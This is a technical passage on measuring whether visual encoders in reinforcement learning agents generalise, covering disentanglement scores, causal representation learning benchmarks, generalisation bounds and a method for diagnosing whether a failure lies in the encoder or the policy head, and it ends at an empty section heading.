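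| Encoder | IRS | Feature importance | Mutual information | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Annealed β-VAE | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| VAE | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

β-TCVAE came first on robustness and last on feature importance. Suter and colleagues trace its low feature importance to two things: its developers had not counted shape as a variable when they tuned it, and only a few of its codes were active. The scores also average over inactive codes in different ways, which can change a ranking. Since Suter and colleagues used each method's published settings without further tuning, the table describes five trained encoders better than it ranks five methods.

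Across all 50 codes, robustness and the mutual information score tended to rise together, but some codes scored well on mutual information and badly on robustness. One code from DIP-VAE tracked scale almost linearly on average. It ranked in the top 18% on feature importance and the top third on mutual information, but in the bottom 4% on robustness. With the scale held fixed, changing the object's orientation or either position coordinate could still shift the code considerably. The other scores did not detect this because each relationship was noisy on its own, and part of the effect appeared only when several variables changed together. A policy head that used this code to measure size would misjudge the size of an object that had only been moved and turned.

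The most robust encoder in the table is also the least informative, which suggests a limitation of the IRS. The score penalises a code for responding to variables it should ignore, but not for missing changes in the variable it should track. Suppose a code is 0 when the cube is on the left half of the stage and 1 when it is on the right. Changes in colour or joint angles never affect the code, so its IRS is a perfect 1. If the stage is 30 centimetres wide and the cube is equally likely to be anywhere along it, the best estimate of the cube's position from this code is the middle of the correct half. This estimate has a typical error of 4.3 centimetres and an R² of 0.75, so it is not accurate enough for touching the centre of a face.

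Moving the cube by 1 centimetre reveals this code's failure, because the code changes in only about one scene in thirty. Suter and colleagues recommend using robustness alongside information-based scores, and this example shows why neither is sufficient alone.

### Running the test in a reinforcement learning environment

A simulator can usually save and restore its complete internal state, which makes exact comparisons possible. The experimenter runs the agent, saves states at random moments, restores each one twice, and changes a single variable in one of the copies. Rendering both copies before the simulation advances and comparing the encoder's outputs shows how the encoding depends on that variable. If the encoder takes several frames, or the variable is a velocity that no single image shows, both copies have to run forward for a few steps with the same actions and random numbers.

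Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, used matched resets with a simulated two-legged robot called Microduck. They started 100 pairs of runs from matching states, changed one velocity command in one run of each pair, set the commands to zero in the other, and let both continue for 25 steps, or one second. The average difference in the robot's velocity k steps later is the effect of the command:

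effect(k) = average of [ v after k steps with do(u = a) − v after k steps with do(u = 0) ]

They then checked whether a dynamics model trained on states read out from the learned codes predicted the same effects. For a command to walk backwards, the model predicted the correct direction and trend but too small a change. Its predictions for a sideways command were closer. A model trained on the true states generally followed the robot's immediate response more closely, which suggests that the codes or the readout, and not just the dynamics model, caused some of the error. The test is narrow because the commands stayed within the range of the training data, and because it checked predictions made from the codes, not how the codes change when a new image arrives.

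For nuisance variables, re-rendering is simpler. The experimenter keeps the physical state, changes only colours, textures or lighting, and draws the image again. CausalWorld makes this easy because users can set a block's colour separately from everything else. Some practical details affect the result:

- If the encoder takes a stack of frames, the cube needs the same new colour in all of them. Otherwise the test shows the encoder a cube that changes colour in mid-movement.
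- The cube has to stay visible. If somebody paints it the colour of the stage, the encoder may lose its position without having confused position with colour.
- Colours from the training range and new colours need separate results. If the codes move only for new colours, the encoder handles familiar colours properly but reads unfamiliar ones differently.

An encoder's training method alone does not determine whether it will pass the test. *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026) describes encoders trained on pairs of rendered images in which some variables were causally linked across the pair and the nuisance variables were independent. The codes recovered most of the linked variables up to an affine transformation. Whether the codes also retained nuisance variables depended on the entropy estimator, the part of the training objective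 that estimates how spread out the codes are.

The triplet test from CITRIS works in the opposite direction, changing the codes and checking the image. Lippe and colleagues combine the codes of two images, taking some blocks from one and the rest from the other. A decoder turns the combined code into a new image, which should match a third image whose true variables are combined in the same way. For instance, one image might show a red cube on the left and the other a blue cube on the right. The position block from the first and the colour block from the second should produce a blue cube on the left. If the position block also encodes some colour, the cube may come out purple.

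This test checks all the blocks together and makes errors visible. But it needs a decoder, which many reinforcement learning agents lack, and a bad decoder can spoil the image even when the codes are right. It also needs the true variables and a dedicated set of images.

On a real robot, nobody can restore an exact state, so actions have to serve as the interventions. Lippe and colleagues also describe an agent's actions as interventions. At random moments, the experimenter can pick at random whether the robot moves one joint slightly or stays still, and record the codes before and after. The movement's effect on each code is the average change with the movement minus the average change without it. The choice has to be random because a trained policy's movements depend on where the cube is.

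The robot's actions can change only what it can influence, so someone still has to repaint the cube or change the lighting to test whether the codes stay constant. A joint movement can also push the cube, and the codes for the cube should then change too, so it is best to analyse trials with contact separately. As with CITRIS, this method cannot distinguish variables that every action changes together.

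### What needs labels and what does not

Checking whether the codes stay still does not require knowing the value of any variable. The experimenter only needs to know that the paint or the lighting changed and the rest of the scene did not. A lamp and a stationary robot are enough to test whether the codes react to lighting. The random-movement test also works without labels, because the commands sent to the robot show which joint it moved, even if nobody measured the result.

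Without labels, no test can establish how accurately a code represents the cube's position, or whether it represents position rather than something that moves with it. Estimating the IRS from recordings also requires labels for every variable involved. Suter and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody could yet validate disentanglement quantitatively without the true variables. Researchers instead used latent traversals, in which they changed one code, decoded the result, and looked at how the picture changed. Traversals help a person guess what a code stands for, but they don't measure error.

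Only part of the training set needs labels. For the finger, someone could measure the cube's position in several hundred images and use those labeled images to fit and check a simple probe. If labels exist but interventions are impossible, the T-MEX test from Yao and colleagues is an alternative, though unlike the IRS it does not measure how far a code can move.

### A real system with known causes

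Causal representation learning methods are guaranteed to separate the true variables if their assumptions hold. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three of these methods on a physical device whose causes they controlled. The device, called a light tunnel, is a box with a coloured light source at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarising filters between them. Five inputs determine the images: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and the angles of the two filters.

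The images depend almost linearly on the lights, except where the camera is overexposed. The polarisers dim the light by a factor that depends on the squared cosine of the angle between them, and reflections from their frames show where each one points. A small network trained with labels predicted the five inputs on new images with an R² of 0.976, so the images do contain the information needed to recover them. The researchers programmed the relations between the inputs, so the experiment tests the assumptions about how causes produce images, but not those about how causes affect one another.

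To find out why a method failed, they repeated each experiment with a simulator that produces similar images without noise.

| Method and score | Ideal value | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method, MCC | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| CITRIS, R² for each variable from its own block | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS, highest R² for a variable from another block | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

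The contrastive method learns by comparing data from different interventions. It received 10,000 images for each of five interventions, one per input, and 10,000 images with no intervention. It recovered the variables fairly well from simulated images but not from real ones, where its causal graph changed with every random start. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is very sensitive to noise in the images, possibly because it has to detect each intervention from small statistical differences.

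CITRIS did poorly on both kinds of data. The block that should have represented a variable predicted it badly, while a block meant for something else sometimes predicted it much better. The original work used the triplet measure to select the best model during training, but the researchers did not, because computing it requires the true variables. Training for twice as long and fixing in advance which codes belonged to which variable did not help.

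The third method, multiview, learns from two kinds of measurement of the same event and should keep the variables that affect both. When the researchers paired the images with sensors that respond only to the lights, it recovered the three colours, with R² values of about 0.81, 0.70 and 0.88 in one typical run. When they paired the images with a sensor that reads a polariser's angle directly, the image encoder failed to recover the angle. This should have been the easier case, because the sensor's reading is almost a linear function of the angle. When the researchers trained the same image encoder with labels, it recovered both angles with an R² of 0.993, so the architecture could read them and something in the self-supervised training caused the failure.

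Gamella and colleagues divide the possible causes into wrong assumptions about the data and failed optimisation, meaning that training did not reach the solution that the theory describes. The contrastive method's performance gap between real and simulated images points to wrong assumptions about noise. They suspect a combination of causes for CITRIS and the multiview method, which did equally badly on both kinds of image. The evidence for failed optimisation seems stronger to us, because the methods failed even on simulated data that were meant to satisfy the assumptions. Too little data, an unsuitable architecture or poor training settings could each be responsible. Real noise might also be a problem, but we cannot detect its effect while the methods fail without it.

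The researchers later published an erratum after discussions with Francesco Locatello, who co-developed the multiview method, and colleagues. In it, they clarify that different inputs to the tunnel produce different images, as the theory requires, and correct a statement about the multiview method's R² scores. The inputs in that experiment were correlated, which explains why the second polariser's angle had an R² of about 0.64 in the typical run above even though the light sensors did not depend on it. That score is therefore not evidence against the method, but the missing polariser angles are, because the method should have recovered them.

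### CausalVerse and the results that followed

CausalVerse is a broader test with 24 simulated scenes, ranging from falling objects to robots and traffic. Chen and colleagues first ran existing methods on scenes that violated some of the methods' assumptions, as often happens in practice. On three sets of images, a network trained with the true labels had an average MCC of 0.99. The best causal method, which relies on differences between several versions of the environment, had an average MCC of 0.58 and an R² of 0.91, which means its codes held most of the information but mixed the variables. On two sets of videos, no method had an MCC above 0.26.

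Violated assumptions explain part of this. The best method on images requires more than twice as many versions of the environment as there are variables that differ between them, and the scenes had only four. When Chen and colleagues generated enough versions for one scene, the MCC clearly improved. In a separate test, using images from one scene instead of four made the method slightly worse. Wrong scene labels hurt it more, lowering its R² to −6.8, far below what guessing the average would achieve.

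Encoders trained under identical causal assumptions can also differ greatly depending on their training objective. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with CausalVerse, kept the causal constraints of two methods fixed and changed only what the encoder had to predict. On images of a ball on a slope, replacing image reconstruction with a contrastive objective raised the MCC from 0.48 to 0.62. On the robot videos, the same change raised it from 0.25 to 0.36, while an objective of filling in hidden parts of the video reduced it to 0.08.

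Sandilya and colleagues reported much higher scores on the same robot scene in October 2026. They took a frozen diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, and trained only a small additional network to turn its internal representation into codes. Their best version had an MCC of 0.683 and an R² of 1.000. But the older methods also did far better in their experiments than in those of Chen and colleagues:

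| Method | MCC, Chen and colleagues | MCC, Sandilya and colleagues | R², Chen and colleagues | R², Sandilya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iVAE | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| CaRiNG | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| TDRL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| IDOL | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The older iVAE came within 0.01 of the new method's MCC, so most of the improvement probably comes from something in the setup, such as the preparation of the videos or the details of the scoring. Published scores from different groups are not comparable even when the scene and the method have the same names. An R² of 1.000 with an MCC of 0.68 means that the codes contain the robot's state but do not give each variable its own code, although in theory the method separates the variables when its assumptions hold.

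The highest scores come from environments that researchers build to fit a method. *TRACE* (2026) reports an MCC of 0.970 for cart position and pole angle, learned from images of a modified CartPole. The score excludes the two velocities. The task has five versions, and each altered version changes a single causal relation, as the method requires.

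## The difference between encoder generalisation and policy generalisation

An agent with an excellent encoder can still fail in a new environment, and errors in an agent's codes don't always prevent it from succeeding there. Experimenters therefore need separate definitions of success for the encoder and the policy to find out which part of an agent needs repair.

### Two definitions

Let v be the relevant variables in a state s, and let g_e be the function that renders states as images in environment e. In the training environment, some function h leads from v to the codes that carry v. The encoder generalises to environment e, within a tolerance ε, if those codes still follow the same function there:

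‖φ(g_e(s)) − h(v)‖ ≤ ε for every state s

The probe test from the previous section checks this in centimetres, as long as the experimenter fits the probe on training images and does not refit it in the new environment. Suppose the position code equals x for red and blue cubes but x + 5 for green ones. A refitted probe would predict the position of green cubes perfectly, but a policy head trained on the codes for red and blue cubes would be 5 centimetres off.

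Policy generalisation concerns the expected return J_e(π) of policy π in environment e, and it needs a stated reference. Three are common:

- the policy's own return in training, which gives the generalisation gap
- the best return that any policy can get in the new environment
- the return of an agent trained in the new environment with the same method and budget

These measures can give conflicting results. If weaker motors limit every policy to a return of 0.60, an agent whose return drops from 0.90 to 0.58 has a large gap but is within 0.02 of the maximum. An agent that earns 0.20 in both environments has no gap, despite performing poorly.

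All four combinations of success and failure can occur with the finger and the cube:

| | Policy succeeds | Policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Codes stay stable | The cube is a new shade of red. Its position code stays the same and the finger touches it. | The cube starts near the edge of the stage. The encoder reads its position correctly, but the head never learned to reach that far. |
| Codes shift | New lighting shifts the codes for the joint angles. The head ignores them because it gets the angles directly as numbers. | The cube is green and its position code is 5 centimetres off, so the finger misses. |

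The bottom-left case is still an encoder failure, even though it doesn't hurt this agent's performance. If someone reused the encoder on a robot without joint sensors, the same shift could ruin the policy.

### What stable codes guarantee

In the ideal case, encoder generalisation is enough for policy generalisation. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, considers a family of block MDPs, in which environments differ only in how states produce observations. If the encoder maps every observation to its underlying state, a policy that acts on the codes and is optimal in the training environments is also optimal in the new ones, because the codes, dynamics and rewards are the same. However, the policy must be optimal from every state in which the new environment can start, and training on a narrow range of starting states does not ensure this.

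Real encoders and models are only approximately right. Zhang and colleagues give a bound on how much such errors can matter. They compare a policy's value in the real environment with its value in a learned model that works only with codes:

|Q^π(x, a) − Q̄^π(φ(x), a)| ≤ (J_R + γ L J_D) / (1 − γ)

- Q^π(x, a) is the expected return in the real environment after observation x and action a, if the agent then follows π.
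- Q̄^π(φ(x), a) is the same quantity in the learned model.
- J_R is the model's largest error in predicting a reward, over all observations and actions.
- J_D is the largest distance between the model's distribution of next codes and the true one. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- L is the most that the policy's value in the model can change per unit of distance between codes.
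- γ is the discount factor.

(J_R and J_D are worst cases here, unlike the average errors with the same letters in the MISA training loss.)

To prove the bound, let E be the largest value error anywhere. Over one step, the reward error contributes at most J_R, starting the next step from slightly wrong codes contributes at most γLJ_D, and the value error from then on contributes at most γE. So E ≤ J_R + γLJ_D + γE, and solving for E gives the bound.

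If J_R = 0.05, J_D = 0.02, L = 10 and γ = 0.99, the bound is (0.05 + 0.99 × 10 × 0.02) / 0.01 = 24.8. Reward errors contribute 5 of this, and errors in the next codes contribute 19.8. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible value is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so small single-step errors allow the model to be wrong by about a quarter of the range. If J_D rose to 0.096, the bound would reach 100 and would no longer rule out any error.

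The bound relates true values across environments because two observations with the same code have the same value in the model. Each observation's true value is within 24.8 of the model's value, so the two true values are within 49.6 of each other. This holds only if J_R and J_D cover the observations of both environments, and an experimenter with only training data cannot measure a worst case over images that nobody has rendered yet.

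A related theorem in the same paper bounds the error of the model's next-code predictions in a new environment by δ + 2KW. Here δ is the error in the training environment, K measures how sharply the dynamics respond to changes in the codes, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the codes the agent visits in the two environments. With δ = 0.02, K = 1 and W = 0.05, the error is at most 0.12.

However, W grows both when the codes shift for the same states and when a perfect encoder is given images of cubes in new places. Re-rendering the same state with a new appearance separates the two. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of measurement on a frozen encoder, with changes to the background, the agent's appearance, and the number of agent-like objects in view. The shifts were concentrated in the directions along which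 the codes varied most in training. A head probably relies on those directions, so it would be risky to assume that the shift doesn't affect it.

### How far apart the codes may drift

Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, bound the change in return directly. Their agent trains on clean images and then faces a distraction f, which changes colours or backgrounds. For a fixed policy and an episode that runs from step 0 to step T, the bound is

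|J_test − J_train| ≤ λζ Σ γᵗ(νᵗ − 1)/(ν − 1) + λε Σ γᵗνᵗ + L_r L_π ϱ (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ)

with both sums running over the steps of the episode. Each of the three terms has its own source:

- ζ is the largest difference between the two environments' dynamics in a single step.
- ε is the largest difference between their starting states.
- ϱ is the largest distance between the codes of a state with and without the distraction, ‖φ(f(s)) − φ(s)‖.

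A gap between two states can grow by at most a factor of ν in one step, and each unit of that gap can change the reward by at most λ. The action can change by at most L_π per unit of change in the codes, and the reward can change by at most L_r per unit of change in the action. A fuller version of the bound adds the error from training on only n episodes, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

If only the appearance changes, ζ and ε are 0 and only the last term remains. With L_r = 1, L_π = 2, ϱ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the return can change by at most 2.0 out of a possible 100. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the distance between representations is the most important factor, because designers cannot control the test environment's dynamics or starting states.

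That figure of 2.0 is too optimistic. The derivation compares the actions with and without the distraction along one shared sequence of states. In a real test, a finger that misreads the cube's position also moves differently, so its next state is different too. If L_a is the most that the next state can change per unit of change in the action, allowing for this adds the term

λ L_a L_π ϱ Σ γᵗ(νᵗ − 1)/(ν − 1)

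This is the dynamics term with L_a L_π ϱ in place of ζ, so a persistent shift in the codes does the same kind of damage as a persistent change in the physics. With λ = 3, L_a = 0.1 and ν = 0.9, the term adds 5.4, for a total of 7.4. The conclusion about representation distance still holds because the extra term is also proportional to ϱ.

The sums can also grow too large to be useful. Two cubes that lie 1 centimetre apart stay 1 centimetre apart if nothing touches them, so ν is at least 1 in the finger's task and usually more. With ν = 1.1, the factor γᵗνᵗ reaches about 5,000 after 100 steps. The bound is therefore better for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting a return.

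Lyu and colleagues trained six algorithms on simulated control tasks for 500,000 steps each, using clean images. They then took trajectories from the clean environment and changed only the colours or replaced the background with moving video. For each pair of original and altered images, they measured how much the codes and the action changed. In walking, spinning and cart-and-pole tasks, both changes were mostly small for the methods known to generalise well (SODA, SVEA and PIE-G). The changes were generally largest for DrQ, which uses only simple image augmentation and often fails in new scenes.

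The pattern did not hold on a fourth task, in which a two-legged walker has to stand. DrQ's codes changed less than those of SVEA and PIE-G under strong colour changes and difficult videos, but its actions changed more. DrQ's head was more sensitive to changes in its codes. On the walking task with distractions, the largest ratio of squared action change to squared code change was 24 for DrQ and 7.8 for PIE-G. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing algorithms by the change in their actions.

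Distances between codes are a poor basis for comparing encoders because they depend on the scale of the codes. Multiplying every code by 10 makes ϱ ten times larger, but if the head then divides its inputs by 10, the policy behaves exactly as before. L_π falls by the same factor, so the product L_π ϱ does not change, even though the encoder looks much worse if judged by ϱ alone.

The experiment supports the bound only loosely. Its main comparison matches the measured deviations with the existing reputations of just six algorithms, so many other differences between them could explain the match. Lyu and colleagues also present scatter plots as evidence that the heads respond smoothly, arguing that some maximum slope covers all the points. But any finite set of distinct points has a maximum slope, so the plots would show one whether or not the heads respond smoothly.

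*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares policies by their actions. If only the images change, the agent behaves in the test environment as a second policy would in the training environment. The paper proves an upper bound on the difference in return that rises with the KL divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ. Comparing action probabilities avoids the scaling problem, but it cannot show whether a change in behaviour began in the encoder or the head.

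### What the bounds leave out

These are all upper bounds, so a small value is reassuring, but a large one doesn't show that the return will fall. For example, new lighting that greatly shifts the unused joint codes increases ϱ without changing the return.

These bounds also give little information about whether the policy is good. The bound of Zhang and colleagues limits the error in a policy's estimated value. If a policy always moves the finger away from the cube, its estimated value can be 0 and be correct. Lyu and colleagues bound the difference between training and test performance, which is also 0 for that policy, and they note that good test performance also requires good training performance.

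Robots also often violate the assumption of smoothness. A fingertip that stops 1 millimetre short of the cube does not move it, but one that goes slightly further can knock it away. Lyu and colleagues allow for jumps of limited size by adding a constant to the bound, and accept that their theory fails if the jumps are unbounded.

Neither bound describes what the policy head learned to do with states it never had to handle, and this is their largest omission. A policy can fail in those states even when the encoder's codes are perfect.

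### Why a head fails on correct codes

Suppose that in training the cube always lies on a diagonal of the stage, so its coordinates x and y are equal. A head that sends the fingertip to (x, y) then earns the same training reward as a second head that sends it to (x, x). When the cube lies at (3, 1), the encoder outputs both coordinates correctly, but the second head sends the fingertip to (3, 3), 2 centimetres away. Both coordinate values appeared in training, but never in this combination. If the cube moved to (20, 20) instead, both formulas would be right, but a neural network trained only on values up to 10 may not match either formula there.

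Which of these heads the agent ends up with depends on the network, the random start and the order of the data.

Lyle shows that the training method can change test performance without changing training behaviour much. The experiment used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels, so an experimenter can train on some levels and test on others. New networks learned to imitate PPO-trained agents using only the training levels. The gap between training and test performance narrowed slightly in most games, though not in Maze. Both the encoder and the head of each new network were trained from scratch, so the improvement could have come from either or both.

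#### Not knowing which environment this is

Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that limited training data creates a problem of hidden information even when every observation reveals the full state. After training, many environments are still consistent with what the agent has seen. Write P(M | D) for the probability of environment M given the training data D. A policy that has to do well in a new environment should then maximise

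E over M drawn from P(M | D) of J_M(π)

The agent does not observe which M it is in, so it faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP) whose hidden part is the environment. Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic POMDP because the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge.

In one of their examples, an agent looks at an image and guesses its label, again and again, until it is right. On training images it can learn every label, so the best policy always gives the same answer. Suppose that for a new image label A has a probability of 0.7 and label B has 0.3, and the agent may make up to ten guesses:

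| Policy | Expected number of guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess A | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 |
| Toss a coin each time | about 2.0 |
| Guess A, then B if A was wrong | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 |

The policy that was perfect in training does worse than a coin flip. An ordinary image classifier does not have this problem, because it makes only one prediction and the most likely label is always the best choice.

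A pushing task can go wrong in the same way. If a gentle push was always enough in training, the policy head may keep pushing gently on a heavier cube that looks the same, without ever trying a harder push. To fix this, the agent needs a memory of what it has tried, or at least some variation in its actions. Ghosh and colleagues approximate the solution with LEEP, which trains several policies on different subsets of the training levels and links them. LEEP outperformed existing methods in tests on four Procgen games.

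#### Features borrowed from the value function

Many agents train one encoder both to choose actions and to estimate the value function, which is the expected return from each state. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that estimating values requires information that the policy does better without.

Their example comes from the Procgen game Ninja, where the goal is always to the right and reaching it earns 10 points. Two levels open with the same arrangement of platform and bombs on different backgrounds. A trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. With a discount factor of 0.99, the opening image is worth 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one, although the best action is the same. Only the background distinguishes the two opening images, so training the shared encoder to predict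 values pushes it to retain background information. The policy head can then depend on the background too, even if the encoder represents the agent and the bombs correctly.

A PPO agent trained on 200 levels seemed to memorise their lengths. Its value estimates rose almost linearly over a Ninja level, as if they tracked the number of remaining steps. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such linear rise.

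Simply using two networks does not work, because the reward signal alone is too sparse and noisy to train the policy's encoder. In DAAC, Raileanu and Fergus therefore train one network on both the policy and the advantage, and a separate one on the value. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour, and it depends less than the value on how long the level is. IDAAC adds a classifier trained to predict which of two observations came first in an episode, and trains the policy's encoder to push the classifier's predictions towards 50/50.

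They trained on 200 levels of each of the 16 games and tested on the full range of levels. The scores below set PPO to 100 in each column, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful:

| Method | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| UCB-DrAC, which augments the images | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG, which separates the two objectives only partly | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
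| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did best on the training levels, but DAAC and IDAAC did better than PPG on the test levels, as the argument predicts. IDAAC's extra classifier added little overall, since the difference between DAAC and IDAAC is much smaller than the variation between runs, which is about 6 points.

The most direct evidence comes from two altered versions of DAAC, tested on four games. One used a single network and added the advantage as another output. The other used separate networks but trained the policy's network to predict the value. Both did worse than DAAC on test levels, so neither the separation nor the advantage explains the gain alone. Raileanu and Fergus also report that agents trained on more levels had higher test scores and larger value errors. This evidence is weaker, because adding levels makes values harder to predict and improves generalisation whether or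 not one affects the other.

These experiments show that sharing an encoder can harm generalisation. Because they measured scores and not codes, they do not show how much of the harm comes from codes that shift and how much from a head that uses stable but irrelevant codes.

### Diagnosis by substitution

To locate a failure, the experimenter can replace one part of the agent's path from state to action and run the task again. There are three useful replacements:

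1. Familiar rendering. At every step, draw the current state in colours from the training range, encode that image, and give the codes to the original head. The action still takes effect in the new environment.
2. True state. Train a separate head on the true relevant variables in the training environment, then run it in the new one.
3. Retrained head. Freeze the encoder and train a new head on its codes in the new environment.

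The returns in this table are invented for illustration. Each agent has a return of 0.90 in training. The reference return is 0.95, from a head trained on the true state in the new environment.

| What is wrong | New environment, no replacement | Familiar rendering | True state | Retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A new colour shifts the position code by 5 cm | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
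| B. A new colour erases the position from the codes | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| C. The cube starts where the head never had to reach | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| D. The codes include position, but the head uses colour | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| E. The encoder reads colour and never read position | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

In A and B, familiar colours restore the return, so the new appearance must have caused the failure. Retraining the head then shows whether the codes have changed but still contain the position, or have lost it. Retraining repairs A, but this does not mean that the encoder generalised, because the map from position to code changed and the new head learned the new map.

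In C, neither familiar colours nor perfect state information helps, because no head was trained for these positions. A heavier cube in a pushing task would produce the same row of results, because retraining also fits the new head to the new physics. To distinguish unfamiliar positions from changed physics, the experimenter can return the cube to familiar positions and change nothing else.

D and E look the same until the head is retrained. Testing with a familiar rendering cannot reveal that an encoder relied on a shortcut from the beginning, so a low score in the familiar-rendering column does not show that the encoder is sound. The colours in that rendering must also be independent of the cube's position. If the experimenter reused the training script, in which red cubes usually lay on the right, both agents would recover to about 0.90, and the new appearance would wrongly seem to be the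 cause of their low scores.

The true-state column has a different weakness, because it replaces the head as well as its input. A head trained on seven clean numbers may do better than one trained on codes because its learning problem is easier. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a gap of this kind in agents that practise skills before they receive a task. Those agents learn successor features, which predict what they will encounter later. Training the encoder together with that predictor made the predictions worse but barely affected the basic features. To keep the original head, the experimenter can train a small network to convert true states into the codes that familiar images would produce. This network needs every variable as input, including colour, and training examples in which the variables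 are independent. Otherwise the network would fill in the colour that usually goes with each position and hide the shortcut in D.

A retrained head may also fail because the codes lack the position, or because the head had too little data or explored too little. Training another head on the true state in the new environment, with the same budget, helps separate these causes. If that head also scores 0.35, the encoder did not cause the failure.

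*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) applied this logic to robot policies that generate actions by gradually removing noise. With long training, these policies became less likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. The visual encoder could affect the size of this decline, but its overfitting could not be the main cause. The decline continued after the researchers froze the encoder, and it appeared again when they trained a new action generator on the frozen codes. It also appeared on five tasks in policies that received the state as numbers, with no visual encoder. These results place the failure in the policy, but they don't show whether the codes would still work in a different scene, because the study compared earlier and later points in training rather than different environments.

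Sometimes a drop in return cannot be attributed to the encoder or the head alone. Suppose a new colour shifts the position code by 2 millimetres, and the head responds so sharply that the finger misses the cube. The drop depends on the product of the shift and the head's sensitivity, so either familiar colours or a smoother head on the same shifted codes would restore the return. The experimenter can still decide whether to repair the encoder or the head by checking whether 2 millimetres is within the encoder's tolerance ε for the task.

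## Which measurements of an encoder predict how well policies generalise

Diagnosis by substitution explains a failure only after the agent has been trained. Training agents takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict how well an agent will handle new conditions by measuring its encoder alone. Disentanglement was an early candidate for this measurement. In the largest direct test, on the robot finger, a simple probe trained under some conditions and tested under others was a better predictor.

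### The case for disentanglement

Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *DARLA*, set out the argument with an agent that should pick up oranges and avoid apples. During training the oranges are in blue rooms and the apples in red rooms, and afterwards they swap. An agent trained end to end may learn one code for "orange in a blue room" and another for "apple in a red room", and neither fits an orange in a red room. If the encoder has one code for the fruit and another for the room, the orange's code stays the same and the policy can carry on as before. The argument has four premises:

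1. The old and new environments share the same underlying variables and differ only in their values or combinations.
2. An encoder can learn to give each variable its own codes from varied images, before it meets any task.
3. The encoder still reads the variables correctly in the new environment.
4. A policy head trained on these codes learns to ignore the irrelevant ones.

The fourth premise does not follow from the others. In the fruit example, the room predicts the fruit perfectly during training, so a head that uses only the room code gets as much reward as one that uses the fruit code. Separate codes make it easy to ignore the room, but the training reward does not favour doing so.

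### DARLA

Higgins and colleagues tested the argument by training an encoder on unlabelled images, freezing it while a policy head learned the task, and then moving the agent to a new environment with no further training.

In a three-dimensional game, the agent earned a point for each can or balloon it collected and lost one for each hat or cake. The encoder's training images showed every object in both a pink and a green room. While the head was learning, balloons and cakes appeared in both rooms, but hats and cans appeared only in the green one. The test put hats and cans in the pink room. Each room held both good and bad objects throughout, so the head had no reason to rely on the room's colour. In a second task, a simulated robot arm had to reach for an object seen from new camera positions and in new colours. The researchers also tried the trained agents on a real arm.

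The encoder was a β-VAE. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a few codes and learns to reconstruct the image from them, and β sets how heavily training penalises the information in the codes. A higher β usually separates the variables better but discards more detail. In the game, the β needed for separation was so high that the reconstructions lost the objects, which take up few pixels but determine the reward. The researchers solved this by training the VAE to reproduce another network's features instead of the raw pixels.

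Higgins and colleagues report that DARLA improved performance in the new environments by a median of 2.7 times over the standard algorithms. It also did better than a version with an entangled encoder. That encoder had a much lower β (0.1 against 1 in the game, and 1 against 175 for the arm), so it retained more information. It used all 32 of its codes in both tasks, while DARLA's encoder used 20 in the game and 8 for the arm. DARLA's advantage over the entangled version could therefore come from separating the variables or from discarding details that would have misled the head.

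The researchers also varied β and found a correlation of 0.6 between disentanglement and reward in the new environment. To measure disentanglement, they trained a linear probe to name the room and the object on some room–object pairs and tested it on the remaining pairs. This is closer to a test of whether the probe generalises than of whether each code depends on one variable. In their example split, each object appears in only one room, so a probe could learn to infer the room from the object and then fail on the held-out pairs, even with perfectly separated codes.

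### Temporal disentanglement

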